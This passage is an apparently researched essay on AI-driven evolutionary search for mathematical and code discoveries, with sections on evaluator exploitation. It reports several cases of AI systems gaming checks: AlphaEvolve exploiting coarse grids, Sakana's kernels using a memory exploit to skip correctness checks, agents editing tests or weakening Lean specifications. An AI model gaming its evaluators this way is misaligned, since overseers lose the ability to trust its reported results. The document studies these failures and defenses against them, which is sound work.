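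*ThetaEvolve* describes a system that does this with reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that earned high rewards more likely in future. In each step, the system picks 32 parent programs, draws 16 new programs from each, and adjusts the model's weights according to the new programs' scores. Copying the best existing program would reliably earn a high reward, so the system penalizes copies.

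The main model had 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. It beat AlphaEvolve's circle packing even without the training. But across two models and four problems, training gave better results than the same search with fixed weights. The trained model also improved programs faster on problems it hadn't trained on, so it had learned something more general than the solution to one problem.

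Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, took the idea further with a system called TTT-Discover. Ordinary reinforcement learning tries to raise the average reward, which favours safe outputs. A search for a record needs only one excellent program, even if all the others are poor. TTT-Discover therefore tries to raise

log E[e^(βR)]

where R is a program's reward, E is the average over the proposer's outputs, and β controls how strongly the best ones count. Suppose that 63 programs get a reward of 1.0 and one gets 1.1. If β is 50, the best program counts e⁵, or about 148, times as much as each of the others, and receives 70% of the total weight. As β grows, only the best program matters. The system adjusts β during the run to keep the training stable, and a penalty discourages the model from moving too far from its original behaviour.

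A typical TTT-Discover run uses gpt-oss-120b, an openly available OpenAI model, and has 50 training steps with 512 samples each. It costs about $500. TTT-Discover lowered the value for Erdős's minimum overlap problem from AlphaEvolve's 0.380924 to 0.380876. It also wrote a routine for graphics processors that ran in 1,161 microseconds, compared with 1,371 for the best human entry in a competition.

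Model size still mattered with this training. *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?* (2026) lists better results for TTT-Discover with gpt-oss-120b than with an 8-billion-parameter model on all three mathematical problems in the comparison. On the overlap problem, the smaller model reached 0.380932, slightly worse than AlphaEvolve's result.

Other experiments found less benefit from training. Beck and colleagues used evolution strategies, which add random noise to a model's weights and then shift the weights towards the best-scoring variants. On circle packing, this raised the average score but lowered the best one. Versions that rewarded the best of several samples didn't solve the problem, and adding training to Hill Sampling brought no significant gain. With a model of about 20 billion parameters and no training, Hill Sampling reached 0.380882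 on the overlap problem, only 0.000006 behind TTT-Discover.

In *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026), reinforcement learning on routines for graphics processors helped for only one or two steps, and then the results got worse. The experiment used a simpler training method than TTT-Discover and 320 samples, compared with TTT-Discover's 25,600. The paper suggests that long training helps mainly when rewards are sparse, because a model quickly learns what it can from a task that gives detailed feedback on every attempt.

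### New results from a single prompt

Evolutionary loops can help find complete proofs, even though partial proofs are hard to score. Gideoni and colleagues cite later work in which a very simple loop rivalled AlphaEvolve at proving open mathematical statements. But the strongest models now often prove new results without any external loop.

This changed quickly during 2026. In February, OpenAI published attempts at ten research problems from a challenge called First Proof, and judged that at least five were probably correct (*first proof submissions*, 2026). People had interacted with the models by hand during the attempts.

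By the start of August, an internal version of OpenAI's Astra model had produced new results on ten problems whose main questions had seen no progress for at least a decade. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes the company as saying the tokens needed to find the solutions would cost about $2,000 in total. But Willison (2026) puts the cost at less than $2,000 per problem, and points out that OpenAI hadn't said how many other problems it had tried without success.

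A much larger release in October gave a better idea of the success rate. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (October 2026) reported that the manuscripts contained solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. According to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), the company had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt for each. The model therefore solved or made progress on about 9% of them.

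Most of these results didn't depend on a database of earlier programs or on new prompts built from high-scoring ones. A strong enough proposer can now produce new mathematics without an external evolutionary loop. It may still iterate, because reasoning models can try an approach, find a mistake and start again before they answer, much as o3 learned to check its contest programs against brute-force solutions. Some of the iteration has probably moved inside the model's reasoning, where counting prompts or candidates no longer measures it.

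## In what sense the results are new

"It's not in the training data—it wasn't even known," Google DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli said of FunSearch's discovery, in a remark that Davis quotes. A stronger-sounding description is that such a result lies "beyond the training distribution", outside the range of texts from which the proposer learned. That phrase can mean at least four things:

- No training text contained the object, such as the cap set itself.
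- No training text contained the program that builds or finds the object.
- The proposer would almost never have written the program from the original prompt.
- The proposer could not have written the program at all.

### Which claims hold up

A construction that beats every published record very probably doesn't appear in any training text. Wang, Motwani and colleagues built a benchmark on this reasoning in *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026). Most of its 113 problems are unsolved, so a model can't have memorized their solutions. GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol each found three new solutions.

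But a new object doesn't require a new idea. Anyone who multiplies two random 300-digit numbers gets a number that probably nobody has ever written down. To avoid counting such results, the benchmark leaves out problems that standard algorithms can solve.

New program text is even easier to produce, because almost any program of a few hundred tokens differs from all earlier programs in its exact wording. This includes AlphaCode's solutions to contest problems that people had already solved.

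A result is better evidence of what a search adds if the proposer would almost never have written the winning program from the original prompt. Without feedback, none of FunSearch's five runs found the complete admissible set of 3,003 vectors. If each run drew a million samples, five million failures suggest that the chance of success per sample was below about one in 1.7 million. On the uncertainty inequality, by contrast, independent sampling reached AlphaEvolve's value for a few dollars, so good programs weren't rare.

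The proposer wrote the program in every one of these cases, so the program was not beyond what it could write. Even from the original prompt, a language model gives every possible token a probability above zero, so no program is strictly impossible unless the sampling settings exclude unlikely tokens. The object a program produces can still be one that the proposer could not write out directly, like AlphaEvolve's function with 50,000 steps.

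### Ordinary edits to unusual programs

A program that the language model is very unlikely to write from the original prompt can be quite likely from a later one, because the loop keeps changing the prompt.

*Bruhat intervals that are large hypercubes* gives a small example. Jordan Ellenberg and four other mathematicians first used FunSearch to look for pairs of permutations (reorderings of n objects) with a large *d-invariant*, a number that roughly measures how complicated the set of permutations between the two is. One run, which tested programs only on n = 11, produced a few lines of code that join ranges of numbers, one of them starting at n/3. The resulting d-invariant was 17 for n = 11 but only 13 for n = 13. A second run started from this program and quickly reached 21 for n = 13 by changing a single line, extending one range slightly and starting another at n/4 instead of n/3.

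Hardly anyone would write that program from scratch, but n/4 is an obvious thing to try for someone looking at the old version.

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) argue in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* that a model trained on a fixed collection of text will eventually stop surprising an observer who has learned that collection. But the model's output also depends on its prompt, and they suggest that changing prompts could recombine concepts indefinitely if some outside measure of validity guided the process. In FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, the evaluator supplies that measure, without which a long series of unusual prompts would probably lead to nonsense.

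### Kakeya sets

Some of AlphaEvolve's constructions are similar enough to published work that a comparison shows how new they are. They concern spaces with finitely many points, where all arithmetic is done modulo a prime number p. A point in d-dimensional space is a list of d numbers from 0 to p − 1, so there are p^d points. A line consists of the p points reached by starting at one point and repeating the same nonzero step until returning to the start.

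A *Kakeya set* contains a complete line in every direction, and the aim is to make it as small as possible. In the 3 × 3 plane, the smallest has seven of the nine points. For large p, the smallest takes up about half of the plane, a quarter of three-dimensional space and an eighth of four-dimensional space. Bounds that Bukh and Chao published in 2021 already fix these fractions, so only the smaller terms in the formulas were left to improve.

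Georgiev and colleagues used generalizer mode, scoring each program on many large primes. In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve found a set with exactly

p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

points, for primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. For p = 101, that is 266,501 of 1,030,301 points. The best earlier formula has the same first two terms, followed by an error of up to some multiple of p.

School algebra is enough to see why the set works. Its main part contains every point (x, y, z) for which both

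x² + y + z + g and x² + y − z + g

are squares modulo p, where g is (p − 1)/4. Now follow a line along which x goes up by 1 at each step, while y and z change by fixed amounts. Each expression becomes x² plus a multiple of x plus a constant. By choosing where the line starts, one can set both constants so that each expression is a perfect square, the trick known as completing the square. The whole line then lies in the set. This covers every direction in which x changes, and two smaller parts in the plane x = 0 cover the rest. About half of all numbers modulo p are squares, so two such conditions leave about a quarter of the space. The value of g affects only how much the parts overlap.

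Deep Think, a Google reasoning system, derived formulas for the sizes of such sets and proved them. AlphaProof, another Google system, formalized one of the proofs so that a computer could check it.

The four-dimensional case was harder, and many of the methods from three dimensions stopped working. AlphaEvolve found a set of about p⁴/8 + 19p³/32 points. Both terms match Bukh and Chao's construction, and the next term may be slightly better. The two constructions turned out to be identical outside a three-dimensional subspace, apart from trivial changes of variable, and fairly similar inside it. That subspace contains 1/p of the points in the space, so for p = 101 the constructions agree on at least 99% of the space.

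The researchers hadn't given AlphaEvolve Bukh and Chao's paper, but it had been public for years, and Gemini may well have learned from it in training. The result doesn't show whether the system reproduced the idea from its training data or rediscovered it. The exact set is probably new, but most of it isn't. In five dimensions, AlphaEvolve again matched the first two terms and improved later ones, which Bukh and Chao hadn't focused on.

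### Nikodym sets and the effect of a hint

AlphaEvolve also searched for Nikodym sets that leave out as many points as possible. For every point in the space, a Nikodym set must contain all the other points on some line through it. In a plane where each coordinate takes q values and q is the square of a prime, AlphaEvolve's sets left out about q log q points without a hint, and about q^1.5 points when the prompt included the hint that this was possible. For q = 101², these figures are roughly 94,000 and 1,030,000 points.

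The hint gave no method, so the proposer could evidently already write the necessary programs, and adding one sentence to the prompt made it much more likely to write them. Anyone who had seen only the runs without the hint might have concluded that the system could not produce the better construction.

Hints of this kind are rarely available for open problems, because someone must already know that a better result exists. Users can still offer ideas, and Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve always did much better when its user was an expert in the problem. When they gave it hints from a paper with a complicated construction, it reproduced the construction in a few hundred rounds and slightly improved it for small primes.

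One of the plane constructions removes about √q parallel parabolas with q points each, or about q^1.5 points in total. Tao (2025), in *New Nikodym set constructions over finite fields*, refined the construction and proved it by hand, but the mathematician Ferdinand Ihringer pointed out that it was a special case of a known one. Even a literature search may not settle whether an object is new, because the earlier version can have a different name.

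The search led to an improvement in three dimensions, though AlphaEvolve's own construction wasn't the final one. That construction removed eight surfaces of about q² points each, some with complicated equations. Deep Think then argued, without a full proof, that removing more surfaces should leave out about 2q² log q points. Tao saw that this was no better than removing points at random, which is easy to analyse.

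However, the argument suggested that removing quadratic surfaces, such as spheres, would work better. About q² lines pass through each point, and a Nikodym set needs only one of them to miss everything removed. A typical line misses a surface when a certain polynomial has no roots. The chance of this is about 0.37 for complicated surfaces but 1/2 for quadratic ones. After k quadratic surfaces are removed, about q²/2ᵏ of the lines through each point miss all of them, so k can be as large as about 2 log q / log 2, or 2.89 log q.

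Deep Think found a flaw in this plan. If a point lies on one of the removed quadratic surfaces, nearly every line through it meets that surface a second time. Tao fixed this by putting some random points back and repairing the few remaining failures separately. Neither idea came from an AI tool. The result is a little weaker than the heuristic figure, but Tao could prove it.

| Construction in three dimensions | Points left out, for large q | Status |
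|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve's eight surfaces | 8q² | suggested by computation |
| Random removal | 2q² log q | proved |
| Tao's construction | 2.44q² log q | proved for odd q |
| Quadratic surfaces, ideal case | 2.89q² log q | open |

Tao describes the final proofs as entirely human, but also says that the computer explorations were instrumental in finding them.

### Results within reach

Georgiev and colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve excels at finding constructions "already within reach of current mathematics", which people had missed because finding the right combination of standard ideas takes time. They think it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need deep new insight.

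According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AlphaEvolve made small improvements on 23 of 67 problems, matched the best known result on 36, and fell short on the rest. Gómez-Serrano told the magazine that an expert might have obtained any one of the results in a few months. His team, who weren't experts in many of the fields, needed a day or two for each. Tao called current models "very good at scouring big lists of problems for low-hanging fruit."

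Other methods can also achieve some of AlphaEvolve's results. ZIB, a research institute in Berlin, reports that a team using the established optimization software FICO Xpress beat AlphaEvolve on circle packing and distance ratios within weeks of the announcement.

A record can also be less useful than the work behind it. *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* (Davis, 2025) compares the kissing arrangement of 593 spheres with two earlier papers that had reached 592. In one of them, the record took up a single paragraph of a 26-page study of geometric symmetries. Davis, who isn't a mathematician, thought that kind of work was more interesting and more likely to lead to further results. The later increase to 604 partly supports this, since it came after researchers found a structure that the new arrangements shared.

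Calling the results "only a combination of standard ideas" may undersell them. Duraisamy (2025) argues in *Math breakthroughs, AI systems & the value of feedback* that creativity is largely combinatorial and that good research is often careful synthesis, with ideas borrowed from neighbouring fields.

The search for permutations is the best example of this. After trying FunSearch, the five mathematicians gave the problem to AlphaEvolve. The best pairs of permutations they knew had a d-invariant of about 2n. Overnight, AlphaEvolve found pairs whose d-invariant grows like n log n. For n = 1,024, that means 5,120 instead of 2,044.

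The mathematicians worked out that when n is a power of two, the program writes the numbers from 0 to n − 1 in binary and reverses the digits of each. For n = 8, the first permutation is 0, 4, 2, 6, 1, 5, 3, 7, and the second is the same list backwards. The mathematicians also proved that the permutations between the two form a hypercube, a cube in many dimensions, with at least half the largest possible dimension. "We didn't ask AlphaEvolve to find big hypercubes," Ellenberg told Quanta Magazine. *Hypercube Richardson varieties from magic words* (2026), by other mathematicians, gives a new proof and studies related geometric shapes.

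People already used these permutations in numerical integration and mathematical finance to spread sample points evenly. The mathematicians searched AlphaEvolve's logs and found no mention of those fields, though some programs referred to reversing bits. The result is a recombination, because a familiar trick solved a problem to which nobody had applied it, but specialists also valued it as a discovery.

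The 2025 verdict applies to AlphaEvolve and doesn't establish a limit on language models in general. Wang and colleagues list several later results on longstanding problems, including Claude Fable 5's explicit counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture.

### How open-ended the search is

Hughes and colleagues call a system open-ended if its outputs remain both novel and learnable to an observer. Novel means that however much the observer has seen, some later output will be harder to predict. Learnable means that seeing more outputs improves the observer's predictions. Television static is not open-ended, because once the observer knows that the picture is random, there is nothing more to learn.

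A single AlphaEvolve run on a fixed problem also eventually stops producing novel results. As a circle packing approaches the best possible one, new outputs differ only in later and later decimal places. Hughes and colleagues describe a similar plateau in AdA, an agent trained on a simulated world with 25 billion possible tasks. AdA's novelty began to level off after about a month because the tasks and the network were not rich enough. They also note that FunSearch works only in specific domains.

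In *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) give another criterion, that open-ended systems don't optimize a fixed, explicit objective. AlphaEvolve does optimize one, which makes it easier to predict what kind of output will survive. But they treat open-endedness as a matter of degree and count FunSearch among the applications of open-ended methods.

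The choice of score can determine which ideas a run keeps. The AlphaEvolve run scored each program by adding up the d-invariants for every n from 10 to 50. Programs that computed the digit-reversing permutations appeared early, but they did badly when n wasn't a power of two, and the final program didn't descend from them. Because the largest possible d-invariant never falls as n grows, the mathematicians could instead have credited each n with the program's best result up to that size, and the early programs would then have scored well. The idea came back later in this run, but another run might have lost it.

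A whole project has more room for surprise, because people keep changing the question. The FunSearch team rewrote the skeleton after noticing a symmetry, Tao replaced complicated surfaces with quadratic ones, and switching to a wider family of functions improved the uncertainty inequality far more than further search had. Much of the open-endedness in these projects therefore came from people. That could change, since Qiushi Engine already tries different mathematical descriptions of a problem by itself.

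## How searches exploit flaws in the evaluator

Selection keeps whatever scores well, and if the evaluator has a flaw, a wrong program can score as well as a right one. Suppose 1 candidate in 10,000 solves a problem, and 1 in 1,000 is wrong but passes because of a flaw. A million samples then contain about 100 correct programs and 1,000 wrong ones that pass, so ten of every eleven passing candidates are wrong. Drawing more samples doesn't change that ratio, as with the filter on AlphaCode's samples.

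In general, if a fraction s of all candidates are real solutions and a fraction f are exploits, the false share of the passing candidates is

f / (s + f)

The false share falls if the proposer gets better at the problem, which raises s, or if someone tightens the evaluator, which lowers f. If 99% of the exploits in the example were blocked, only one passing candidate in eleven would be false. The false share rises on harder problems. If one candidate in ten million solves the problem and the flaw is as easy to hit as before, only about one passing candidate in 10,000 is a real solution. A pass on a very hard problem therefore deserves more suspicion than a pass on an easy one.

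If the evaluator returns a score, drawing more samples can make the selected result worse. If one sample in 1,000 is an exploit and every exploit outscores every real solution, best-of-n selection returns an exploit about 10% of the time with 100 samples, 63% of the time with 1,000, and almost always with 10,000. In an evolutionary loop, the exploit also goes into later prompts, and the proposer writes variations on it.

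### Tests that wrong programs pass

Li and colleagues measured how often wrong programs pass the tests in several collections of programming problems, including CodeContests, which they built for AlphaCode. From each collection, they took 50 problems that one of their smaller models had apparently solved and read one accepted program for each problem.

| Collection | Average tests per problem | Accepted programs that were wrong |
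|---|---|---|
| APPS | 21 | 60% |
| HumanEval | 8 | 30% |
| CodeContests, original tests | 12 | 62% |
| CodeContests, final version | 204 | 4% |

HumanEval's false-positive rate was measured with only 200 samples per problem, against a million for CodeContests, which helps explain why it looks low for so few tests. Drawing more samples doesn't change the share of passing programs that are wrong on any one problem, but it adds harder problems to the "solved" list, and most of the programs that pass on those problems are wrong.

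To cut the false positive rate from 62% to 4%, Li and colleagues made new tests by randomly changing existing inputs, for example by raising or lowering a number. They ran 30 correct human solutions on each new input and kept it only if all 30 gave the same output. They also dropped problems whose tests were still too weak. The new tests were better at catching wrong answers than slow programs. In the final version, 46% of accepted programs were either wrong or used a method too slow for the largest inputs the problem allowed. AlphaCode's contest rankings don't have this weakness, because Codeforces judged those submissions with its own tests.

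More tests of the same kind can't catch a failure that nobody thought to test for. Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*, describes a coding agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data, a change that passed every test.

### Conditions checked approximately

Many mathematical problems require a condition to hold at infinitely many points, such as a function never being negative. A simple evaluator checks only finitely many of them. Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve exploited such checks, and they call this behavior a "cheating phenomenon".

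A made-up case shows how badly such a check can fail. Let the evaluator test whether a function is negative at x = 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1. The function

f(x) = −sin²(100πx)

is exactly zero at all 101 points and negative everywhere between them. It passes, although it breaks the condition almost everywhere. A random function would hardly ever do this. A search that gets a higher score for more negative functions will be drawn towards it, because the gaps between the points are the only places where it can cheat.

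Georgiev and colleagues also saw AlphaEvolve exploit unreliable answers from cheap language models used in some experiments. This flaw is harder to fix than a coarse grid, because a programmer can add more points to a grid, but nobody has a list of the inputs that a language model will get wrong.

### Sakana AI's fast kernels

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which combined language models with evolutionary search to translate machine-learning code into CUDA kernels, low-level routines for Nvidia's graphics processors. The company said the kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than the original code.

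Outsiders couldn't reproduce the gains. Import AI (2025), a newsletter, reports that a Twitter user examined some of the kernels and found cheating. Sakana AI issued a correction within days. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) quotes the company as saying that the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code", which let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. The company made its evaluation code more robust and said it would revise its results.

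An evaluator for kernels has to check that the output is correct and measure how long the kernel takes. A kernel that passes the correctness check without doing the computation will get an extremely good time. For example, the evaluator may compute the correct answer for comparison and then release the memory that held it. A kernel that requests a block of memory and returns it unchanged can receive that same block, with the correct answer still in it.

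A reported 100-fold speed-up on code that specialists had already tuned should have been a warning in itself. By the formula above, the rarer real speed-ups of that size are, the more likely a reported one is to be false.

### Overfitting to public scores

An evaluator that works as intended can still mislead if it tests only a small sample of the cases that matter. Pelleriti and colleagues also looked for this problem in their records of evolutionary runs. Their ten programming tasks came from AtCoder contests that give each program a score instead of a pass or fail. During the search, the systems received scores on public tests. Afterwards, Pelleriti and colleagues re-scored each successive best program on the private tests that AtCoder uses for its final rankings.

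They state that two of the four systems overfit on at least 30% of their problems, meaning that the public score rose while the private score fell. By their own counts, three systems did: EvoX on 3 of 8 problems, OpenEvolve on 3 of 9 and ShinkaEvolve on 2 of 6. GEPA overfit on 1 of 7.

Six of these nine losses were small, between 1 and 69 points on AtCoder's rating scale. The other three were 489, 1,610 and 1,995 points. On one problem, OpenEvolve gained 1,606 points on the private tests while ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610, though both had improved their public scores. On another problem, three of the four systems overfit. Pelleriti and colleagues conclude that the choice of problem predicted overfitting better than the choice of system, which suggests that some public test sets were too unrepresentative to guide a search.

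### Winners picked by luck

Some evaluators give a different score each time they run the same candidate. Gideoni and colleagues found this in searches for *scaffolds*, programs that decide how to question a language model and combine its answers. They compared independent sampling with ShinkaEvolve and an earlier system called ADAS. Each search chose the scaffold that did best on questions from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. The researchers then tested the chosen scaffolds on the 2025 questions.

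The accuracy of every chosen scaffold dropped by more than 10%. A majority vote over several answers dropped by only about 5%, and it beat every scaffold the searches had found. The 2025 questions were probably harder, which would explain the smaller drop but not why the scaffolds dropped further.

Luck can explain much of that difference. The searches evaluated each scaffold on the full set of questions only three times. Gideoni and colleagues estimate that it would take more than 60 evaluations to reduce the standard deviation of the measured accuracy to half a percentage point. With three evaluations, the standard deviation is about 2.2 points. If 50 scaffolds were all equally good, the top scorer's measured accuracy would be about 5 points above its true accuracy. When Gideoni and colleagues evaluated the winners ten times instead of three, the accuracy fell even on the 2024 questions.

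Evaluating every scaffold 60 times would be expensive, so they suggest a cascade that re-tests only the best 20% or so, which costs about half as much. They also suggest comparing single runs instead of averages. A scaffold that scores 12% nine times out of ten and 100% the tenth time has a higher average (20.8%) than one that always scores 20%, but it loses nine single-run comparisons out of ten. With both changes, independent sampling found a scaffold about as good as a majority vote over ten answers, which is a more reliable but modest result for automated design.

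### The overoptimization curve

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how the real value of an output changes as selection by a flawed score gets stronger. Collecting human judgments on every answer would have cost too much, so a large reward model stood in for the human judge. It labelled pairs of answers, and the evaluators were smaller reward models trained on those labels. Best-of-n selection then used a small model's scores to choose answers, and the large model's scores served as the true reward.

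The small model's score kept rising with n. The true reward rose, levelled off and fell, closely following

R(d) = d(a − bd)

Here R is the gain in true reward over an unselected answer, d is the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b are positive numbers that depend on the reward model. Gao and colleagues drew up to 60,000 samples per question and used the best-of-n formula to calculate the KL divergence for each n.

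The square root makes sense if scores follow a bell curve. Moving such a curve up by m standard deviations produces a KL divergence of m²/2, so the gain in score is proportional to the square root of the divergence. The number a is the true reward gained per unit of d at the start, when a higher score usually does mean a better answer. As selection moves towards more extreme scores, errors account for more of each further increase. The gain per extra unit of d is a − 2bd, which reaches zero at

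d = a / (2b)

At this peak, the true reward is a²/(4b) above its starting level. Past the peak, answers get worse as their scores rise, and at twice the peak's value of d the true reward is back at its starting level.

With a = 1 and b = 0.2, chosen only for illustration, the formula gives these values:

| Samples | d | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
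| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 1 billion | 4.44 | 0.50 |
| 200 billion | 5.00 | 0 |

The decline is slow because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. Here, 100 samples are enough to get more than 90% of the best possible gain, so stopping early gives up little.

Ordinary random error wouldn't make the true reward peak and then fall as n grows. If the score were the true reward plus independent bell-shaped noise, the highest scorers would be partly lucky, but their average true reward would still rise with n. The fall has to come from answers that score high because of features that stop correlating with quality at the extreme. This is the third form of Goodhart's law in *Embedded Agency*.

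Later work has made the curve look less universal. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, scored each answer with several reward models and combined the scores cautiously, for example by taking the lowest. In a similar experiment, this nearly eliminated the decline for best-of-n. But Eisenstein and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles only reduce the problem, because all the models in an ensemble can make the same mistake.

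Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) showed in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the outcome depends on how common extreme scoring errors are. If they are much more common than under a bell curve, a system can reach an arbitrarily high score with very little KL divergence and no real improvement, so limiting the divergence doesn't guarantee any benefit from the optimization. The KL divergences plotted in 2022 are also less exact than they seemed, because the best-of-n formula gives only an upper bound.

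The smooth decline is also specific to learned reward models. A bug in an ordinary evaluator can reduce the real value to zero as soon as one sample triggers it, as in the quantilizer example with overlapping circles.

### Making evaluators harder to exploit

Some approximate checks can be replaced with exact ones, as AlphaEvolve's evaluator for matrix multiplication does by rounding the weights. For a condition on a continuous function, a bound on the slope can extend the check to the values between test points. If the test points are a distance h apart and the slope is never steeper than L, the function can't drop by more than Lh/2 between a test point and the midpoint to the next one. An evaluator that requires a value of at least Lh/2 at every test point therefore guarantees that the function is never negative. In the sine example, L is about 314 and h is 0.01, so the function fails the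 check because its value at the test points is 0 and it would need to be at least 1.57.

An exact evaluator computes its score correctly, but the score can still leave out something people care about, as it did with the database that stored nothing. For AlphaEvolve's change to a chip circuit, Google DeepMind (2025) separately required the new circuit to pass verification that it still computed the right results.

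Held-out tests catch candidates that fit the public tests too closely, as long as nobody uses the held-out tests to choose among candidates. If a team scores a hundred finalists on the private tests and publishes the winner, those tests have become part of the selection, and the winner's private score is inflated too. *EPOCH* (Guo, Mo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed to avoid this. Each proposal must include an explanation of why it should work and a test that could refute the explanation. After the search, the system freezes the chosen program and runs it on new inputs, and the result can't influence the choice.

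During development, EPOCH averaged 0.65 on twelve algorithm-design tasks, 0.12 ahead of the next best system. On 32 unused inputs for each of seven tasks, its average lead over that system was 0.04. The two figures cover different sets of programs, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of the original lead didn't carry over to the unused inputs. Guo and colleagues caution that passing a challenge supports a claim only for the cases the challenge covered.

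People or other models can also read the winning code. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents problems on which they could easily cheat, for example by copying the expected outputs into the program or editing the test files. A language model that judged the results was highly effective at detecting clear cases, and held-out tests improved detection only minimally. This is consistent with what Georgiev and colleagues saw with cheap models, because their search could try thousands of programs against the model's answers, whereas a search can't optimize against a judge that reads the program only after the search has finished.

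Human review has the same advantage, and it is practical because people have to read only the winner, though this is slow when the winner is complicated. For AlphaEvolve's three-dimensional Kakeya sets, the researchers could compare Deep Think's formulas with the actual sizes for several primes. In four dimensions, the proof gave no exact formula and was too difficult for AlphaProof to formalize, so they had to check the proof by hand.

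### Proof checkers as evaluators

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs as code, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. A proof covers every input that the statement mentions, not just the ones someone chose to test, so a proof checker is a very strong pass/fail evaluator. Its main drawback in 2025 was that AI systems could produce only fairly simple proofs. AlphaProof could formalize a Kakeya proof only if Lean's mathematical library already contained everything the proof needed.

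That limit has moved a long way. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's agents wrote over three million lines of Lean proof to verify the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal, down to the machine instructions.

Quantum algorithms need proofs more than most programs do, because ordinary computers can't simulate the large ones and no quantum computer can run them yet. In *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI*, Shirobokov, Jaderberg and colleagues (2026) had teams of Gemini 4 agents write quantum programs together with Lean proofs that the programs were correct and stayed within a stated resource limit. The limit applied to the number of qubits times the number of T gates, which are resource-intensive operations on error-corrected machines.

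One task was to compute the arcsine function, for which the best published method has a cost of more than 108 million. The agents first used a restricted kind of circuit that an ordinary computer can test in seconds, and reduced the cost to 415,000. With the proof checker Lean as the evaluator, they could drop the restriction, and the cost fell by another 11%, to 370,000. Most of the improvement therefore came from ordinary testing, and Lean extended the search to circuits that such testing could not check. For a simulation used in fusion research, where the circuit was far too large to test, the agents cut the cost by a factor of 11.8.

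A proof checker can also have loopholes. The agents could edit the files they worked in, so they might have weakened the theorem, changed a definition or added a convenient axiom. An axiom that 0 equals 1 is enough to prove anything. Shirobokov and colleagues therefore kept a frozen copy of the specification, the file that defines what the agents have to prove. A separate program compared every submission with this copy and rejected any that changed the theorems or definitions or used disallowed axioms.

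The kernel still doesn't check whether the formal statement is the one people meant. In Lean, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, and dividing by zero also gives 0, so a formula copied from a textbook can mean something different in Lean. A theorem with contradictory assumptions is true whatever it concludes. *FaithSieve* (2026) states that a formal result is strong evidence only when the Lean statement faithfully expresses the original claim.

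Such mistakes are common when AI systems do the translating. *Lean-GAP* (2026) cites an earlier project, FormalMATH, in which 60.7% of the statements that Lean accepted as well formed failed a check of their meaning. In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) reports that Lean experts quickly found mistranslations, and warns that one false translation in a shared library could invalidate every result that relies on it.

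A statement can also be correct but too weak. Lorica describes lean-zip, a compression program with a Lean proof that compressing and then decompressing any data returns the original. This property is essential, but a program that left all data unchanged would have it too. A search for the fastest program with this property would probably find one that leaves the data unchanged.

In the quantum work, people had to review only the specification, which is much shorter than the proofs. In the fusion task, one line of the specification required the circuit to be accurate only for states that electrons can physically occupy, and at most two electrons can share a point in space. The agents' largest saving came from a circuit that handles up to two electrons at a point correctly and gives up accuracy for three or more. This was legitimate because the researchers had intended the condition. If they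 had excluded some states by mistake, the agents could have exploited the error in the same way, and Lean would have accepted the proof.

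## Whether weak individual steps keep the whole search weak

Most of the edits that led AlphaEvolve to its 48-multiplication method were familiar tricks, but together they reached a result that specialists had missed for decades. That is awkward for mild optimization. As an argument, the difficulty runs like this:

1. Given its prompt, the proposer writes fairly typical programs.
2. Repeated selection among such programs can produce a result that the proposer would almost never have written from the original prompt.
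3. People trust the proposer's ordinary output because they have experience with it, and that experience doesn't cover such a result.
4. So a limit on each step does not limit the whole search.

Osogami (2025) makes a closely related argument about AI agents in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*. He argues that developers can find and remove actions that are harmful by themselves, and that combining a few of the remaining actions adds little risk. But nobody can be certain that thousands or millions of optimized actions in a row are safe, and Osogami wants regulators to prohibit such sequences.

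Google DeepMind's 2025 paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes the opposing intuition of people who want to limit optimization. They expect that finding a way to cheat takes more optimization pressure than finding the behavior they want. The argument above allows for this, since a limit on the total strength of a search might still stop it after it finds a real solution and before it finds an exploit. The argument only rules out getting the same protection by limiting each step separately.

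### The guarantee over repeated choices

For a single choice, a quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times that of its base distribution. Now suppose a system makes T choices in a row and quantilizes each one. Every step can make an action up to 1/q times more likely, so together the steps can make a whole sequence of actions up to

(1/q)ᵀ

times more likely. The guarantee weakens by the same factor. With q = 0.1 and T = 20, the factor is 10²⁰. This is the trouble with repeated games that MIRI acknowledged when it announced the quantilizer.

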